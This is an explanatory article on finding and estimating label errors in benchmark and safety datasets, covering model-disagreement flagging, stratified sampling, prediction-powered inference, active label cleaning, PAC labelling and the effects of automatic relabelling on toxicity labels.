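The fit of a curve is its average log-likelihood, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the curve assigned to each model's actual response, averaged over all models. Values closer to 0 mean a better fit.

| | Fit with ceiling 1 | Fit with ceiling 0 | Difference |
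|---|---|---|---|
| Hard item, correct label | −0.585 | −0.644 | −0.06 |
| Mislabelled item | −0.611 | −0.494 | +0.12 |

For the mislabelled item, the best-fitting rising curve is a nearly flat line at 30%, the overall average, while a falling curve follows the data closely. The difference is positive, so the method flags the item. The reverse is true for the hard item. Counting votes over all the models would also favour the correct label here, but it wouldn't distinguish a mislabelled item from a very hard, correctly labelled one if both were at 30%.

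One of the real flagged items asks how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The given answer is 150, and the correct answer, 240, isn't among the options. The error came from an older dataset of arithmetic problems. The two fits differed by 0.105.

### The test on seven benchmarks

Land and Bikel collected answers from 114 models released between 2023 and 2026 to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. In four of the benchmarks, the task is to pick the best of two or more chatbot responses. The other three contain multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. The forced-ceiling method flagged 874 items.

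Measuring precision requires reference labels. Nobody had checked all these items by hand, so GPT-5.4 supplied the labels. For each item, it read up to three models' arguments for the given label and up to three for the most popular alternative, then chose "mislabel", "label correct", "subjective" or "unsure". The table compares several ways of ranking the items.

| Score | Mislabels in top 100 | Mislabels in top 200 | Mislabelled or subjective in top 874 |
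|---|---|---|---|
| Forced ceiling | 98.0% | 95.0% | 81.0% |
| Disagreement among the ten best models | 89.0% | 91.5% | 78.6% |
| Fitted ceiling | 95.0% | 87.0% | 73.8% |
| Disagreement among all models | 80.0% | 73.5% | 66.2% |

The first two columns leave out subjective items, so a reviewer working down the actual list would also come across some of them. In the last column, a subjective item counts as a hit.

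Counting how many of the ten best models reject the label works almost as well as the forced-ceiling method, finding 183 mislabels in the top 200 compared with 190. Most of the useful information seems to come from the strong models' disagreement with the label, with the curves adding a modest improvement, mainly near the top of the list. The forced-ceiling method's advantage also depends on having many models. Its precision in the top 100 was 90.0% with 29 models but 71.0% with seven, slightly below the 75.0% for simple disagreement. The owner of a new safety dataset is more likely to have answers from seven models than from 114.

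GPT-5.4 judged about 710 of the flagged items and about 3% of the unflagged items (some 550) to be mislabelled or subjective. As a rough estimate, these published figures suggest that the method found a little over half of the doubtful items.

### Agreement with a model is not the same as being right

The 95% precision means GPT-5.4 agreed with 95% of the flags in the top 200. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models, so it helped produce the pattern it later judged. When Land and Bikel reran the method without it, the ranking was practically the same, and precision in the top 100 was still 98%. This shows that the result doesn't depend on GPT-5.4's own answers but, as they acknowledge, doesn't rule out a bias that GPT-5.4 shares with the other strong models.

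They also manually checked every item whose difference was above 0.05, except those in GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. They concluded that GPT-5.4 detects many failures accurately but sometimes accepts a given label when "subjective" would be a better verdict. This check is reassuring about the items at the top of the list, but the precision figures still depend on GPT-5.4's labels.

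GPQA Diamond provides a different check, because experts wrote the questions and two other experts had to answer each one correctly. If all its labels are right, every flag is false. The method flagged six of 165 items, or 3.6%, which is not far below the 4.6% for all fitted items. Only one of the six was among the top 200. The usual cause seems to have been that strong models chose a tempting wrong option while weak models guessed. A wrong label can produce the same pattern of answers, so Land and Bikel treat the flags as items to review, not as corrections.

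The models may share a bias towards length. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that language models prefer longer and more detailed answers. RM-Bench, which supplied 596 of the 874 flagged items, tests for this preference. In its hard chat items, the given label ranks a short response above a long, well-formatted one with planted factual errors. The method flagged 32% of the fitted items in that group, the highest share of any group.

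Some of these labels are plainly bad. In one, the preferred response to a request for a program is a single sentence that repeats the request. Whether other labels are wrong depends on the labeling rule. One request is for a Java program that tests whether a number is a power of three. The preferred response describes a method but gives no code, while the other gives working code with a wrong exponent in the explanation. Land and Bikel call this a mislabel, and most users would probably agree. But if the rule is to prefer the response without the planted error, the label is correct, and the models' judgment is evidence against the rule.

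### Errors that models share

The case for using several models is that they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with four models that are each right 65% of the time. If their errors were independent, all four would be wrong on only 1.5% of items (0.35⁴).

Their results suggest that the errors aren't independent. Claude Opus 4.6 alone wrongly flagged 15 of the 132 correct items, but the majority vote wrongly flagged 25. If the errors were independent, each of the other three models would have to be wrong on more than half of the correct items to produce that many false flags. Yet no model disagreed with more than 45.4% of BIRD's reference queries overall, including the faulty ones. The vote leaves out queries that fail to run, which might account for part of the difference. Models probably find the same questions difficult and misread them in similar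 ways.

Shared errors of this kind produce false flags, which a reviewer can catch. An error that every model accepts is more troublesome because it produces no flag. SALUS found only four of the seven errors caused by inconsistent data in BIRD. All four models queried the same flawed tables, so their results often did not reveal a problem.

The benchmark audit has the same limitation, which affects safety items most. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items on which all the generative models gave the same answer, because a curve can't be fitted usefully to such items. They also removed 137 items with tied or invalid results. Safety subsets make up about a fifth of the 20,986 items but about half of those removed. The filters removed roughly 23% of the safety items and 5% of the others.

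In 27 of the unanimous items, every generative model rejected the given label. Land and Bikel inspected these by hand and judged 22 mislabelled and five subjective, so every unanimous rejection pointed to a doubtful label. One of the 27 items asks why white clouds shouldn't be allowed near schools. The response labelled as preferred makes general remarks about school safety in China, while the other points out that the question makes no sense.

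In the other 1,658 unanimous items, every model accepted the given label. Many of these are safety items, which Land and Bikel attribute to broad agreement on clear cases. That is probably right for most of them, since a refusal to help with an obvious crime is easy to recognise. But developers train many chatbots on similar data and with similar ideas of what is harmful, so the models may also share a mistake, such as treating a harmless medical question as dangerous. If the annotators made the same mistake, all the models would accept the wrong label.

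Models can also learn the errors directly. Land and Bikel measured how often reward models (models trained to score chatbot responses) agreed with the given labels on the flagged items in the preference benchmarks. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed 78% of the time, compared with 38% for comparable models. Its developers trained it on 40 million pairs of responses drawn from public preference datasets. That data may have included some of the faulty labels, or the developers may have tuned the model too closely to the benchmarks. Outsiders can't tell, because the training data for that version isn't public.

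One such model among 114 makes little difference to the curves. But if most of the strong models had learned the same wrong labels, abler models would match those labels more often, and a mislabelled item would look like an ordinary hard one. Land and Bikel removed models whose patterns of right and wrong answers were too similar, but pairs with a correlation of up to 0.78 remained. They accept that the 114 models are equivalent to fewer than 114 independent ones.

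Adding more models of the same kind would do little to uncover errors that all of them miss, so someone has to read a sample of the items that no model flagged.

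## Checking a sample by hand

People who check labels by hand usually start with the flagged items, where errors are easiest to find. This measures the flagging method's precision but not the dataset's error rate, which also depends on the errors the method missed. To estimate that rate, reviewers must also check a sample of the unflagged items, chosen at random with equal probability. Picking out odd-looking texts instead would make the dataset seem worse than it is.

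### Combining the two samples

The error rate of the whole dataset is a weighted average of the rates in the two groups:

error rate = W_f × p_f + W_u × p_u.

W_f and W_u are the flagged and unflagged shares of the dataset, and p_f and p_u are the error rates reviewers find in the two samples. Statisticians call these groups strata and the result a *stratified estimate*.

The invented dataset of 10,000 conversations from earlier has 300 errors among the 500 flagged items and 300 among the other 9,500. Reviewers check 200 items from each group and find 120 errors among the flagged ones and 6 among the rest. The estimated error rate for the whole dataset is 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 3% = 5.85%, close to the true 6%.

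The standard error measures how much this estimate would vary from one pair of samples to the next. With n_f and n_u for the numbers of items checked, it is

√(W_f² × p_f(1 − p_f) ÷ n_f + W_u² × p_u(1 − p_u) ÷ n_u),

or 1.16 percentage points here. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from 3.6% to 8.1%.

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the unflagged items, which make up 95% of the dataset, so an even split is a poor way to estimate the error rate. Checking 400 items drawn at random from the whole dataset would give almost the same interval without any flags. The standard error is smallest when the number of checks in each group is proportional to W × √(p(1 − p)), here about 53 flagged items and 347 unflagged ones. This split reduces the margin from 2.3 points to 1.8. A plain random sample would need about 630 checks to match that.

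The same samples give an estimate of recall. Flagged errors make up 3% of the dataset and all errors make up 5.85%, so the method found about 51% of the errors. The interval is wide, roughly 32% to 70%, because the estimate depends on only six errors in the unflagged sample.

The formula is only approximate when a sample contains so few errors, and if reviewers find none, it gives that group an uncertainty of zero. When n random items contain no errors, reviewers can instead use about 3 ÷ n as the upper limit on the error rate, with 95% confidence. For example, if 300 random unflagged items contain no errors, up to about 1% of the unflagged labels could still be wrong.

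### The study of 2,000 comments

The safety framework includes a check of this kind for its toxicity labels. The 2023 version of *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* reports the check in the main text and lists the resulting 90% saving among the paper's contributions. The 2024 conference version reports the same figures in an appendix and no longer lists the saving as a contribution.

Zhu and colleagues drew 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged comments at random, and in-house annotators found wrong labels on 415 of the flagged comments and 189 of the unflagged ones. The program had flagged 415 of the 604 errors in the sample, which the paper reports as a hit rate of 68.71%.

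That hit rate depends on checking equal numbers of flagged and unflagged comments. Flagged comments are half of the sample but only 4.82% of the dataset. If the annotators had checked 2,000 unflagged comments instead of 1,000, they would have found about 378 errors among them, and the hit rate would have been 52% with the same program and data.

Weighting each sample by its group's share of the two million comments gives the table below. The counts are calculated from the paper's figures and don't appear in the paper.

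| | Label errors | Correct labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40,000 | 56,400 | 96,400 |
| Not flagged | 359,800 | 1,543,800 | 1,903,600 |
| Total | 399,800 | 1,600,200 | 2,000,000 |

The error rate is about 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of 17.7 to 22.3%. The program's recall is about 10%, not 69%. Its precision of 41.5% is only about twice the base rate, so a reviewer would find errors about twice as fast by reading the flagged comments as by reading comments at random.

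The flags were much more reliable in one direction than in the other:

| Change proposed by the program | Flags checked | Flags confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "non-toxic" to "toxic" | 903 | 342 | 37.9% |
| "toxic" to "non-toxic" | 97 | 73 | 75.3% |

The cut-off of 0.3 may explain part of the difference. A comment is labelled "toxic" if three raters in ten object to it, so a new annotator could easily side with the other seven. A "non-toxic" label means that more than 70% of the raters saw nothing toxic, so an annotator would have to be stricter than most of them to overturn it. Whatever the cause, the annotators thought most of the changes to "toxic" were wrong, so it is risky to make such changes automatically.

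### Where the 90% saving comes from

The claimed saving is for a reviewer who wants to find toxic comments labelled "non-toxic". The program proposes changing the label to "toxic" for 4.352% of all comments. Of these proposals, 37.87% are correct, so reading the flagged comments finds mislabelled toxic comments amounting to 1.648% of the dataset. Zhu and colleagues assume that 3% of all comments are toxic but labelled "non-toxic". Comments labelled "non-toxic" make up 86% of the dataset, so a reviewer reading them at random without the program would need to read 86 × 1.648 ÷ 3 = 47.24% of all comments to find the same number. The saving is 1 − 4.352 ÷ 47.24 = 90.8%.

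Most of these numbers cancel out, because 1.648 is just 4.352 times the precision. What remains is

saving = 1 − base rate ÷ precision.

The base rate here is the share of "non-toxic" labels that are wrong, or 3 ÷ 86 = 3.5%. The saving is large because this rate is low, but the rate is calculated from an assumed 3% that the study didn't measure.

The unflagged sample allows a rough check on the assumed figure. Unflagged errors amount to about 18.0% of all comments. At most 13.5% can be harmless comments labelled "toxic", because only 13.5% of all comments are unflagged and have that label. The remaining 4.5% must be toxic comments labelled "non-toxic". Adding the 1.6% found through the flags gives a minimum of 6.1%, twice the assumed figure. At the lower end of the confidence interval, the minimum is still 3.8%. If all the unflagged errors were toxic comments labelled "non-toxic", the total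 would be 19.6%.

| Toxic comments labelled "non-toxic", as a share of all comments | Base rate among "non-toxic" labels | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (assumed in the paper) | 3.5% | 91% |
| 6.1% (minimum from the unflagged sample) | 7.1% | 81% |
| 10% | 11.6% | 69% |
| 19.6% (maximum from the unflagged sample) | 22.8% | 40% |

The program probably saves work on this task, but 90% looks too high given the study's own evidence. The formula also assumes that a flagged comment takes no longer to judge than a random one, which may be optimistic if the flags include many borderline cases. The saving applies only to errors the program can find. If the rate of hidden toxic comments is 6.1%, the flags would reveal about a quarter of them, and a reviewer would have to look for the rest among the unflagged comments.

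By checking separate samples of unflagged comments, 500 labelled "toxic" and 500 labelled "non-toxic", the annotators could have measured the base rate that Zhu and colleagues had to assume.

### Conflicting error rates for one dataset

In the smaller check mentioned earlier, from the appendix of the conference version, one annotator judged 200 random items from each of three datasets with the help of ChatGPT's explanations. By the annotator's judgments, cleaning raised label accuracy from 91.0% to 95.3% for toxicity, from 89.3% to 95.9% for BeaverTails and from 91.5% to 96.6% for SafeRLHF.

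These gains are surprisingly large. The program changed 4.82% of the toxicity labels, so about 94% of its changes would have to be right to raise accuracy by 4.25 points. The larger study confirmed only 41.5% of the changes. For SafeRLHF, the gain of 5.1 points exceeds the 4.46% of labels changed in the whole dataset, which is possible only if the sample contained a higher share of changed labels than the dataset did. A sample of 200 would include only about ten changed labels, so some luck is likely. Still, if the true precision were 41.5%, at least nine of ten changes would be correct in only about one sample in 400. The published percentages are also not multiples of 0.5, as shares of 200 items would be, and the paper doesn't explain why.

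There are now several error rates for the same toxicity labels:

| Basis | Share of labels that are wrong |
|---|---|
| Labels flagged by the program | 4.8% |
| Check of 200 items | 9.0% (5 to 13%) |
| Study of 2,000 comments, weighted | 20.0% (17.7 to 22.3%) |
| Transition matrix, after undoing the supposed balancing of the sample | about 21% |
| Transition matrix as published | 22.7 to 29.7% |
| Study of 2,000 comments, unweighted | 30.2% |

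Some of these estimates are easy to set aside. The 4.8% is only the share of comments that were flagged, and the unweighted 30.2% comes from a sample in which flagged comments are ten times as common as in the full dataset. The published matrix conflicts with the number of toxic labels, and the corrected matrix depends on a conjecture. That leaves the two human checks, whose intervals don't overlap.

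The annotators in the two checks may have applied different standards. The annotator in the smaller check had read ChatGPT's reasons, which could easily influence a decision about a borderline comment. The in-house annotators may have been stricter or more lenient than the original raters, in which case many of the "errors" they found are differences of opinion.

Plain mistakes by the reviewers could have a similar effect. If the true error rate is e and reviewers misjudge a share r of all items, the rate they measure is

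e(1 − r) + (1 − e)r.

If 9% of the labels were actually wrong, reviewers who misjudged about 13% of comments would measure an error rate of 20%, and most of the errors they reported would be their own. These mistakes mainly inflate the count among unflagged comments, where real errors are rarer, so the program's true recall would be about 20% instead of 10%. But its true precision would be about 38%, so reviewers' mistakes wouldn't explain the much better result in the smaller check. The simplest test would be to have other annotators label the same 2,000 comments without seeing the first verdicts.

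The larger study gives the better estimate of how often careful outsiders would dispute these labels. We can be less sure whether a fifth of the labels are wrong, because that depends on how far we trust a single group of annotators to judge something as subjective as toxicity.

The problem is worse for cleaner datasets, because checking them requires reviewers who are more accurate than the labels. If 0.5% of labels are wrong and reviewers misjudge 2% of items, they will measure an error rate of about 2.5%, five times the true rate.

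### Using a judge to sharpen the estimate

A language-model judge can read the whole dataset cheaply, but its own error count is biased. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and co-authors introduced in *Science* in 2023, keeps the judge's count and uses a human sample to correct it. *Local Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) describes the correction as a "rectifier" estimated from the labelled data. For an error rate the formula is

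estimate = average prediction over all items + average of (human verdict − prediction) over the sample.

Each verdict is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one. The prediction can be a flag, also 1 or 0, or the judge's probability that the label is wrong.

In the invented dataset, the method flags 5% of all items. Suppose reviewers check 400 items drawn at random and find 12 errors that the method missed and 8 false flags. Adding the correction of (12 − 8) ÷ 400 = 1% gives an estimated error rate of 6%. The margin of error is 2.2 points, only slightly smaller than the 2.3 points they would get by counting the errors in the sample and ignoring the flags.

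A better judge helps much more. If it flagged 600 items, 540 of them correctly, and missed 60 errors, the same 400 checks would give a margin of 1.1 points. Counting alone would need about 1,880 checks to match that. Fewer checks are enough because the uncertainty now depends on how often the judge and the reviewers disagree (1.2% of items here) rather than on how often the labels are wrong (6%). When errors are fairly rare, the method therefore needs fewer checks than counting alone if the judge is wrong less often than the labels are.

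The toxicity flags fail this test. Missed errors and false flags together amount to 20.8% of comments, slightly more than the label errors, so using the flags as predictions would make the estimate less precise than a plain random sample. Multiplying the predictions by a suitable factor in both parts of the formula limits this loss of precision. With the best factor for these flags, about 0.23, the variance is 1.5% lower than without them, so they barely help estimate the error rate.

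The method guarantees that the confidence interval contains the true rate about as often as its stated confidence level, however poor the judge is. A bad judge only makes the interval wider. The guarantee requires correct human verdicts on a random sample from the same dataset that was not used to train or tune the judge. It does not apply to individual labels.

Safety evaluations need corrections of this kind. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses 6,442 human-verified samples to test how well language models judge whether an attack on a chatbot succeeded. Standard judges significantly overestimated the attacks' success, and the paper examines how reported success rates change after correcting for the judges' errors. It also warns that an attack may appear more successful only because it exploits a judge's tendency towards false positives. A correction measured on one kind of attack may therefore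 be wrong for another, so each kind needs its own human-checked sample. Labelled datasets from different sources probably need separate samples too.

### Correcting the most labels within a budget

A dataset's owner may care more about removing errors than about knowing the error rate. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure for correcting as many labels as possible with a fixed number of new annotations. A classifier ranks the items, and annotators label the top item one after another until one label has a majority, with the original label counted as a vote. The procedure then moves down the list until the budget runs out, and it can retrain the classifier on the corrected labels along the way.

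For an item with one given label, the ranking score is

score = −log(probability of the given label) − entropy of the predicted probabilities.

The first part is the ordinary loss. Entropy is high when the classifier gives similar probabilities to several classes, which suggests that annotators will also disagree and take longer to reach a majority.

Suppose two texts have the label "safe" and the other options are "violent" and "hateful". The classifier gives "safe" a probability of 0.02 for both texts, so both losses are 3.91. For text A it gives 0.96 to "violent" and 0.02 to "hateful", and for text B it gives 0.49 to each. The entropy is 0.20 for A and 0.78 for B, and subtracting it from the loss gives scores of 3.72 and 3.13. Both labels look equally wrong, but A should take less work to correct, so it comes first in the review.

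With only two classes and one label per item, the entropy term makes little difference to the ranking. If q is the probability of the other label, the score simplifies to q × log(q ÷ (1 − q)), which rises steadily with q once q is above 0.5. Items whose labels the classifier contradicts therefore come first, in the same order as under plain loss. For a dataset labelled "safe" and "unsafe", a reviewer can use the loss alone, at least until they have checked all the labels that the classifier contradicts.

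Bernhardt and colleagues tested the method by simulation on CIFAR10H, which has an average of 51 human annotations for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and on a set of 26,600 chest X-rays. They drew each simulated annotation at random from the labels that real annotators had given the image, so new labels could also be wrong. At the start, 15% of the CIFAR10H labels and 12.7% of the X-ray labels were wrong. To reach 90% correct labels, even a standard classifier's ranking needed 2.5 times fewer annotations than random order on CIFAR10H and three times fewer on the X-rays. The paper's headline figure is "up to 4×" fewer.

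Relabelling also improved a model trained on the data. A standard classifier trained on 5,000 CIFAR10H images, 30% of them wrongly labelled, reached 64.1% accuracy on clean test images. After simulated annotators had relabelled about a third of the images, it reached 68.4%, or 70.9% if a stronger model had ranked the images. With perfect labels, it reached 73.6%.

These savings are for images, and they depend on the ranking working about as well on the user's own data. A ranked review also gives no upper bound on the number of errors that remain. The reviewed items are deliberately unrepresentative, so their errors can't be used to estimate errors in the rest of the dataset. The user still needs to check a random sample to estimate how many errors remain.

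### Limiting the errors that remain

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) describes a method for limiting the share of wrong labels in a dataset. The user chooses a maximum error rate ε and a risk α. With probability at least 1 − α, at most a share ε of the resulting labels are wrong. The method keeps cheap labels where they seem reliable, and experts label the rest. The cheap labels can come from a model, paid annotators or a simple rule, so the method also works on a dataset's existing labels, with a label score as the measure of uncertainty.

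In this invented example, 10% of a dataset's 10,000 labels are wrong. The owner wants to be 95% confident that at most 5% are wrong, and experts first label a random sample of 500 items. For simplicity, the sample has exactly the same error rates as the dataset.

| Items, from least to most uncertain | Wrong labels | Errors so far, as a share of all items | Upper limit from the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
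| first 5,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| next 3,000 | 210 | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| next 1,000 | 250 | 5.1% | 6.7% |
| last 1,000 | 490 | 10.0% | 12.2% |

The owner sees only the last column. The upper limit is below 5% for the first 8,000 items and above it for the first 9,000, so the owner keeps the given labels of the first 8,000 and sends the other 2,000 to the experts. Including the roughly 400 items sampled from the first 8,000, the experts label about 2,400 items instead of 10,000. About 2.6% of the final labels are wrong. Dividing the list more finely would move the cut-off somewhat past 8,000 and save a few more expert labels.

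The method looks at many possible cut-offs, but only one of their upper limits needs to hold. The number of errors kept can only grow as the cut-off rises, and the method stops at the first cut-off whose upper limit exceeds ε. To go too far, it would have to pass the first cut-off where the true error share exceeds ε, which can happen only if the upper limit there is too low. The chance of that is at most α.

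The guarantee holds for any dataset and any measure of uncertainty, although a poor measure requires more work from the experts. The upper limit must be calculated by a valid method, a condition that *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) states explicitly when restating the result. The simple calculation in the example is only approximate for small samples, and Candès and colleagues mostly used a stricter one for their tests on categories. The guarantee also assumes that the experts' labels are correct, so the disagreement between the two toxicity checks would undermine it as much as any other estimate.

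The tests used data with existing expert labels, 1,000 repetitions, and a value of 5% for both ε and α. The last column gives the error rate that the final labels stayed below in 95% of the runs.

| Task | Source of cheap labels | Errors in cheap labels | Expert labels saved | Errors in final labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of articles | GPT-4o | 37.7% | 13.8% | 4.1% |
| Headlines on global warming | GPT-4o | 24.8% | 28.1% | 4.6% |
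| Misinformation | GPT-4o | 18.6% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| ImageNet photographs | ResNet-152, an image classifier | 21.7% | 59.6% | 4.7% |

Of these tasks, detecting misinformation is the most similar to safety labelling, and experts still had to label more than 80% of the texts. GPT-4o made fewer mistakes on this task than on the headlines but saved less work, presumably because its stated confidence predicted its mistakes less well. On the political articles, GPT-4o alone saved 13.8% of the expert labels and Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved 8.4%, but sending each article to the more suitable of the two saved 41.6%. Current models might do better.

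A simpler rule can save more expert labeling, but it doesn't guarantee that the error rate stays within the limit. When Candès and colleagues accepted every GPT-4o label with a stated uncertainty below 10%, they avoided half of the expert labeling for misinformation, but 7.1% of the final labels were wrong. For the global-warming headlines, 10.1% were wrong, twice the limit.

The guarantee's main weakness for safety data is that it covers only the overall error rate. If 3% of the texts in a dataset are harmful, the labels can meet a 5% limit even when every harmful text is marked "safe". The method allows other measures of error, so the owner could count a missed harmful text as ten ordinary errors, or set a much lower limit for the items labelled "safe" and run the procedure on them separately. Either choice would send more items to the experts.

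## What happens when flagged labels are changed automatically

Changing flagged labels automatically avoids the cost of having people check each one, but correcting a label is a separate task from detecting an error. Pickler and colleagues note that relabelling in practice may leave errors in place or introduce new ones, although their benchmark assumes that every detected error is corrected.

With two classes there is only one possible replacement, so the effect is easy to calculate. Changing a wrong label makes it right, and changing a right label makes it wrong. If a program changes a share f of all labels with precision p, then

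change in accuracy = f × p − f × (1 − p) = f × (2p − 1).

Automatically changing flagged labels raises accuracy only if precision is above 50%, meaning that more than half of the flagged labels are wrong. With more than two classes, a wrong label can also be changed to another wrong label, which doesn't affect accuracy.

The formula is useful whenever a paper reports how many labels were changed. *Protect* (2025), which presents a set of safety filters, reports that a teacher model changed about 21% of the original labels in the training data, mostly by clearing items that had been marked as failures. Label accuracy would rise by about 17 percentage points if 90% of these changes were right, and fall by about 4 if only 40% were.

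### The toxicity labels

The program of Zhu and colleagues changed 4.82% of the toxicity labels in Civil Comments. The precision of 41.5% from the study of 2,000 comments gives this result:

| Change | Share of all labels | Precision | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "non-toxic" to "toxic" | 4.35% | 37.9% | −1.06 points |
| "toxic" to "non-toxic" | 0.47% | 75.3% | +0.24 points |
| All changes | 4.82% | 41.5% | −0.82 points |

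Based on these figures, the program would have improved the dataset slightly if it had made only the second kind of change. But the smaller check of 200 items showed a gain of 4.25 points, which would require a precision of about 94%.

Besides luck, different standards in the two checks could explain some of the gap. The dataset's cut-off of 0.3 makes such a difference likely. Suppose 40% of people find a comment toxic. Its true label is "toxic" because 40% is above the cut-off, but if only three people rated it, there is a 22% chance that none of them objected and it was labelled "non-toxic". A program that changes the label to "toxic" is right by the dataset's rule, but a single annotator who judges the comment afresh will call it non-toxic 60% of the time. If many comments are like this, the larger study would understate the program's precision.

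*Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* doesn't report how many of the 200 comments had changed labels or whether the in-house annotators applied the cut-off, so its figures don't show whether cleaning made the toxicity labels better or worse. BeaverTails and SafeRLHF had only the smaller check, whose samples contained roughly 14 and 9 changed labels respectively. The paper warns in its ethics statement that changing accurate labels could add errors and worsen a model's biases.

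### Models trained on the changed labels

Zhu and colleagues also tested the changes indirectly, by fine-tuning (further training) BERT and GPT-2 on the original and the cleaned labels. The 2024 version of the paper adds Llama 2. These models date from 2018, 2019 and 2023, so the results are early evidence.

Comparing the two versions of a model requires test labels, which may also be wrong. The paper uses three kinds of test set. In the first, each model is tested on the same kind of labels it was trained on, either original or cleaned. The second, the consensus set, keeps only items whose original and cleaned labels agree. The third, for toxicity only, has labels that ChatGPT or human annotators reviewed.

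These are BERT's results on the first two. The scores for comments are F1, because harmful comments are rare, and those for conversations are accuracy.

| Dataset | Matching labels: trained on original → cleaned | Consensus set: trained on original → cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 69.83 → 73.49 | 72.52 → 74.28 |
| Severe toxicity | 7.86 → 46.48 | 8.25 → 26.53 |
| Obscene | 53.20 → 50.94 | 54.36 → 55.47 |
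| BeaverTails | 88.44 → 92.14 | 91.64 → 92.05 |
| SafeRLHF | 86.04 → 91.38 | 90.22 → 91.28 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 49.72 → 68.81 | 48.01 → 63.16 |
| Anthropic Red-Team | 79.26 → 82.13 | 82.12 → 82.88 |

Training on the cleaned data did not always improve results, although the paper describes that data as "consistently" better. On matching labels, the scores for obscene comments fell for both BERT and GPT-2 (from 51.46 to 50.62 for GPT-2). Llama 2, which judged which of two conversations was more harmful, improved from 63.74% to 70.32% on matching labels and from 70.16% to 72.21% on the consensus set.

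### Why matching labels make cleaning look good

The first comparison is circular because the program changes test labels as well as training labels when they disagree with those of similar texts. This makes the cleaned test labels easier to predict, even where they are wrong.

Suppose a test set includes 1,000 politely worded messages, of which 100 are threats correctly labelled "harmful". Most of their neighbours are harmless, so the program changes all 100 labels to "harmless". If a model treats every polite message as harmless, its measured accuracy on them rises from 90% to 100%, although it still misses every threat.

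On BeaverTails, BERT's gain was 3.70 points on matching labels but only 0.41 points on the consensus set. If about 7% of the test items are disputed, as in the whole dataset, BERT's scores imply that it agreed with the program on about 54% of the disputed items after training on the original labels and about 93% after training on the cleaned ones. BERT learned to repeat the program's changes, and it probably would have done so whether they were right or wrong.

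Zhu and colleagues argue that the consensus set's labels are likely to be more credible than the original ones, and that using it rules out bias from the cleaning program. Using it does make the comparison fairer, because both versions of the model have to predict the same labels on the same items. But its labels may be only slightly more credible. According to the study of 2,000 comments, 81% of the consensus labels for toxicity are right, compared with 80% of the original ones.

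The consensus set also doesn't fully rule out the program's bias, because the program decides which items to leave out. In the example above, all 100 threats would disappear from the test, so a model that had learned to overlook them would score no worse. The set can show whether cleaning helped or harmed a model on undisputed items, but not whether the changes themselves were right. On BeaverTails, SafeRLHF and Red-Team, cleaning helped BERT and GPT-2 a little, by 0.1 to 1.1 points.

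The large gain for severe toxicity needs a different explanation. An F1 score of 8% suggests that the model trained on the original labels almost never classified a comment as severely toxic. If the program mostly added labels marking comments as harmful, as it did for toxicity, the retrained model would classify more comments as severely toxic, and its F1 score could rise even if many of the added labels were wrong. Lowering the original model's cut-off for severe toxicity might have had a similar effect without changing any labels.

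### The human-reviewed test

On the 2,000 comments that human annotators had reviewed, BERT's F1 score rose from 47.33% to 53.89% and GPT-2's from 41.27% to 55.16%. The same annotators had rejected most of the program's changes, although this looks like the most convincing of the tests. Both findings can be true because of how the F1 score is calculated.

For the 1,000 flagged comments, which are half of the test set, the annotators' verdicts allow a direct comparison of the two sets of labels:

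| Labels on the 1,000 flagged comments | Accuracy | F1 score for "toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Cleaned | 41.5% | 53.9% |

The cleaned labels are wrong more often than the original ones but have a far higher F1 score. F1 does not count correctly labelled non-toxic comments, so labels that mark many comments as toxic can score well. Marking all 1,000 comments as toxic would give an F1 score of 53.6%. The models' scores may therefore have improved only because the models had learned to call more comments toxic.

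The changes to "toxic" mislabelled 1.64 harmless comments for every toxic comment they caught. A developer who considers a missed toxic comment more than 1.64 times as bad as a false alarm would prefer the changed labels, despite their lower accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues built the ChatGPT-reviewed test by keeping all the original test comments and having ChatGPT decide the disputed labels. BERT's F1 score rose from 65.69% to 73.26% and GPT-2's from 61.41% to 71.41%. This test doesn't have an excess of flagged comments, but the result depends on ChatGPT's judgement and, again, on using F1 as the measure.

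Researchers can avoid most of these problems by starting from trusted labels. In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022), Chong, Hong and Manning prepared three versions of each test set: one clean, one with deliberately added errors, and one corrected by their detection method. Researchers can use the clean version to check whether the corrections help.

### Independent tests of the program

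In *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added errors to five datasets and let the program Docta change the labels it flagged. The chance of an added error depended on the item's content. The table gives the results for Docta's ranking method, where precision is the share of changed labels that ended up right.

| Dataset | Classes | Precision, 20% errors | Errors left | Precision, 40% errors | Errors left |
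|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait (headlines) | 2 | 85.4% | 3.7% | 68.5% | 21.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 10 | 79.3% | 8.4% | 67.5% | 23.5% |
| AG News (articles) | 4 | 73.2% | 11.3% | 61.4% | 29.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 100 | 47.6% | 32.5% | 40.8% | 47.9% |
| CodeXGLUE (program code) | 2 | 23.6% | 38.9% | 40.6% | 44.7% |

The method worked very well on the headlines with 20% errors. The formula for two classes implies that it changed about 23% of the labels and corrected nearly all the errors. On the code, it changed about 36% of the labels and nearly doubled the error rate. One likely reason is that pieces of code with different labels can look almost the same, as can harmful and harmless answers to the same request.

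The results also depended on the kind of error. On CIFAR-10 with 40% label errors, Docta's ranking method left 10.2% of the labels wrong when the errors were random, but 28.3% when similar classes were mistaken for each other.

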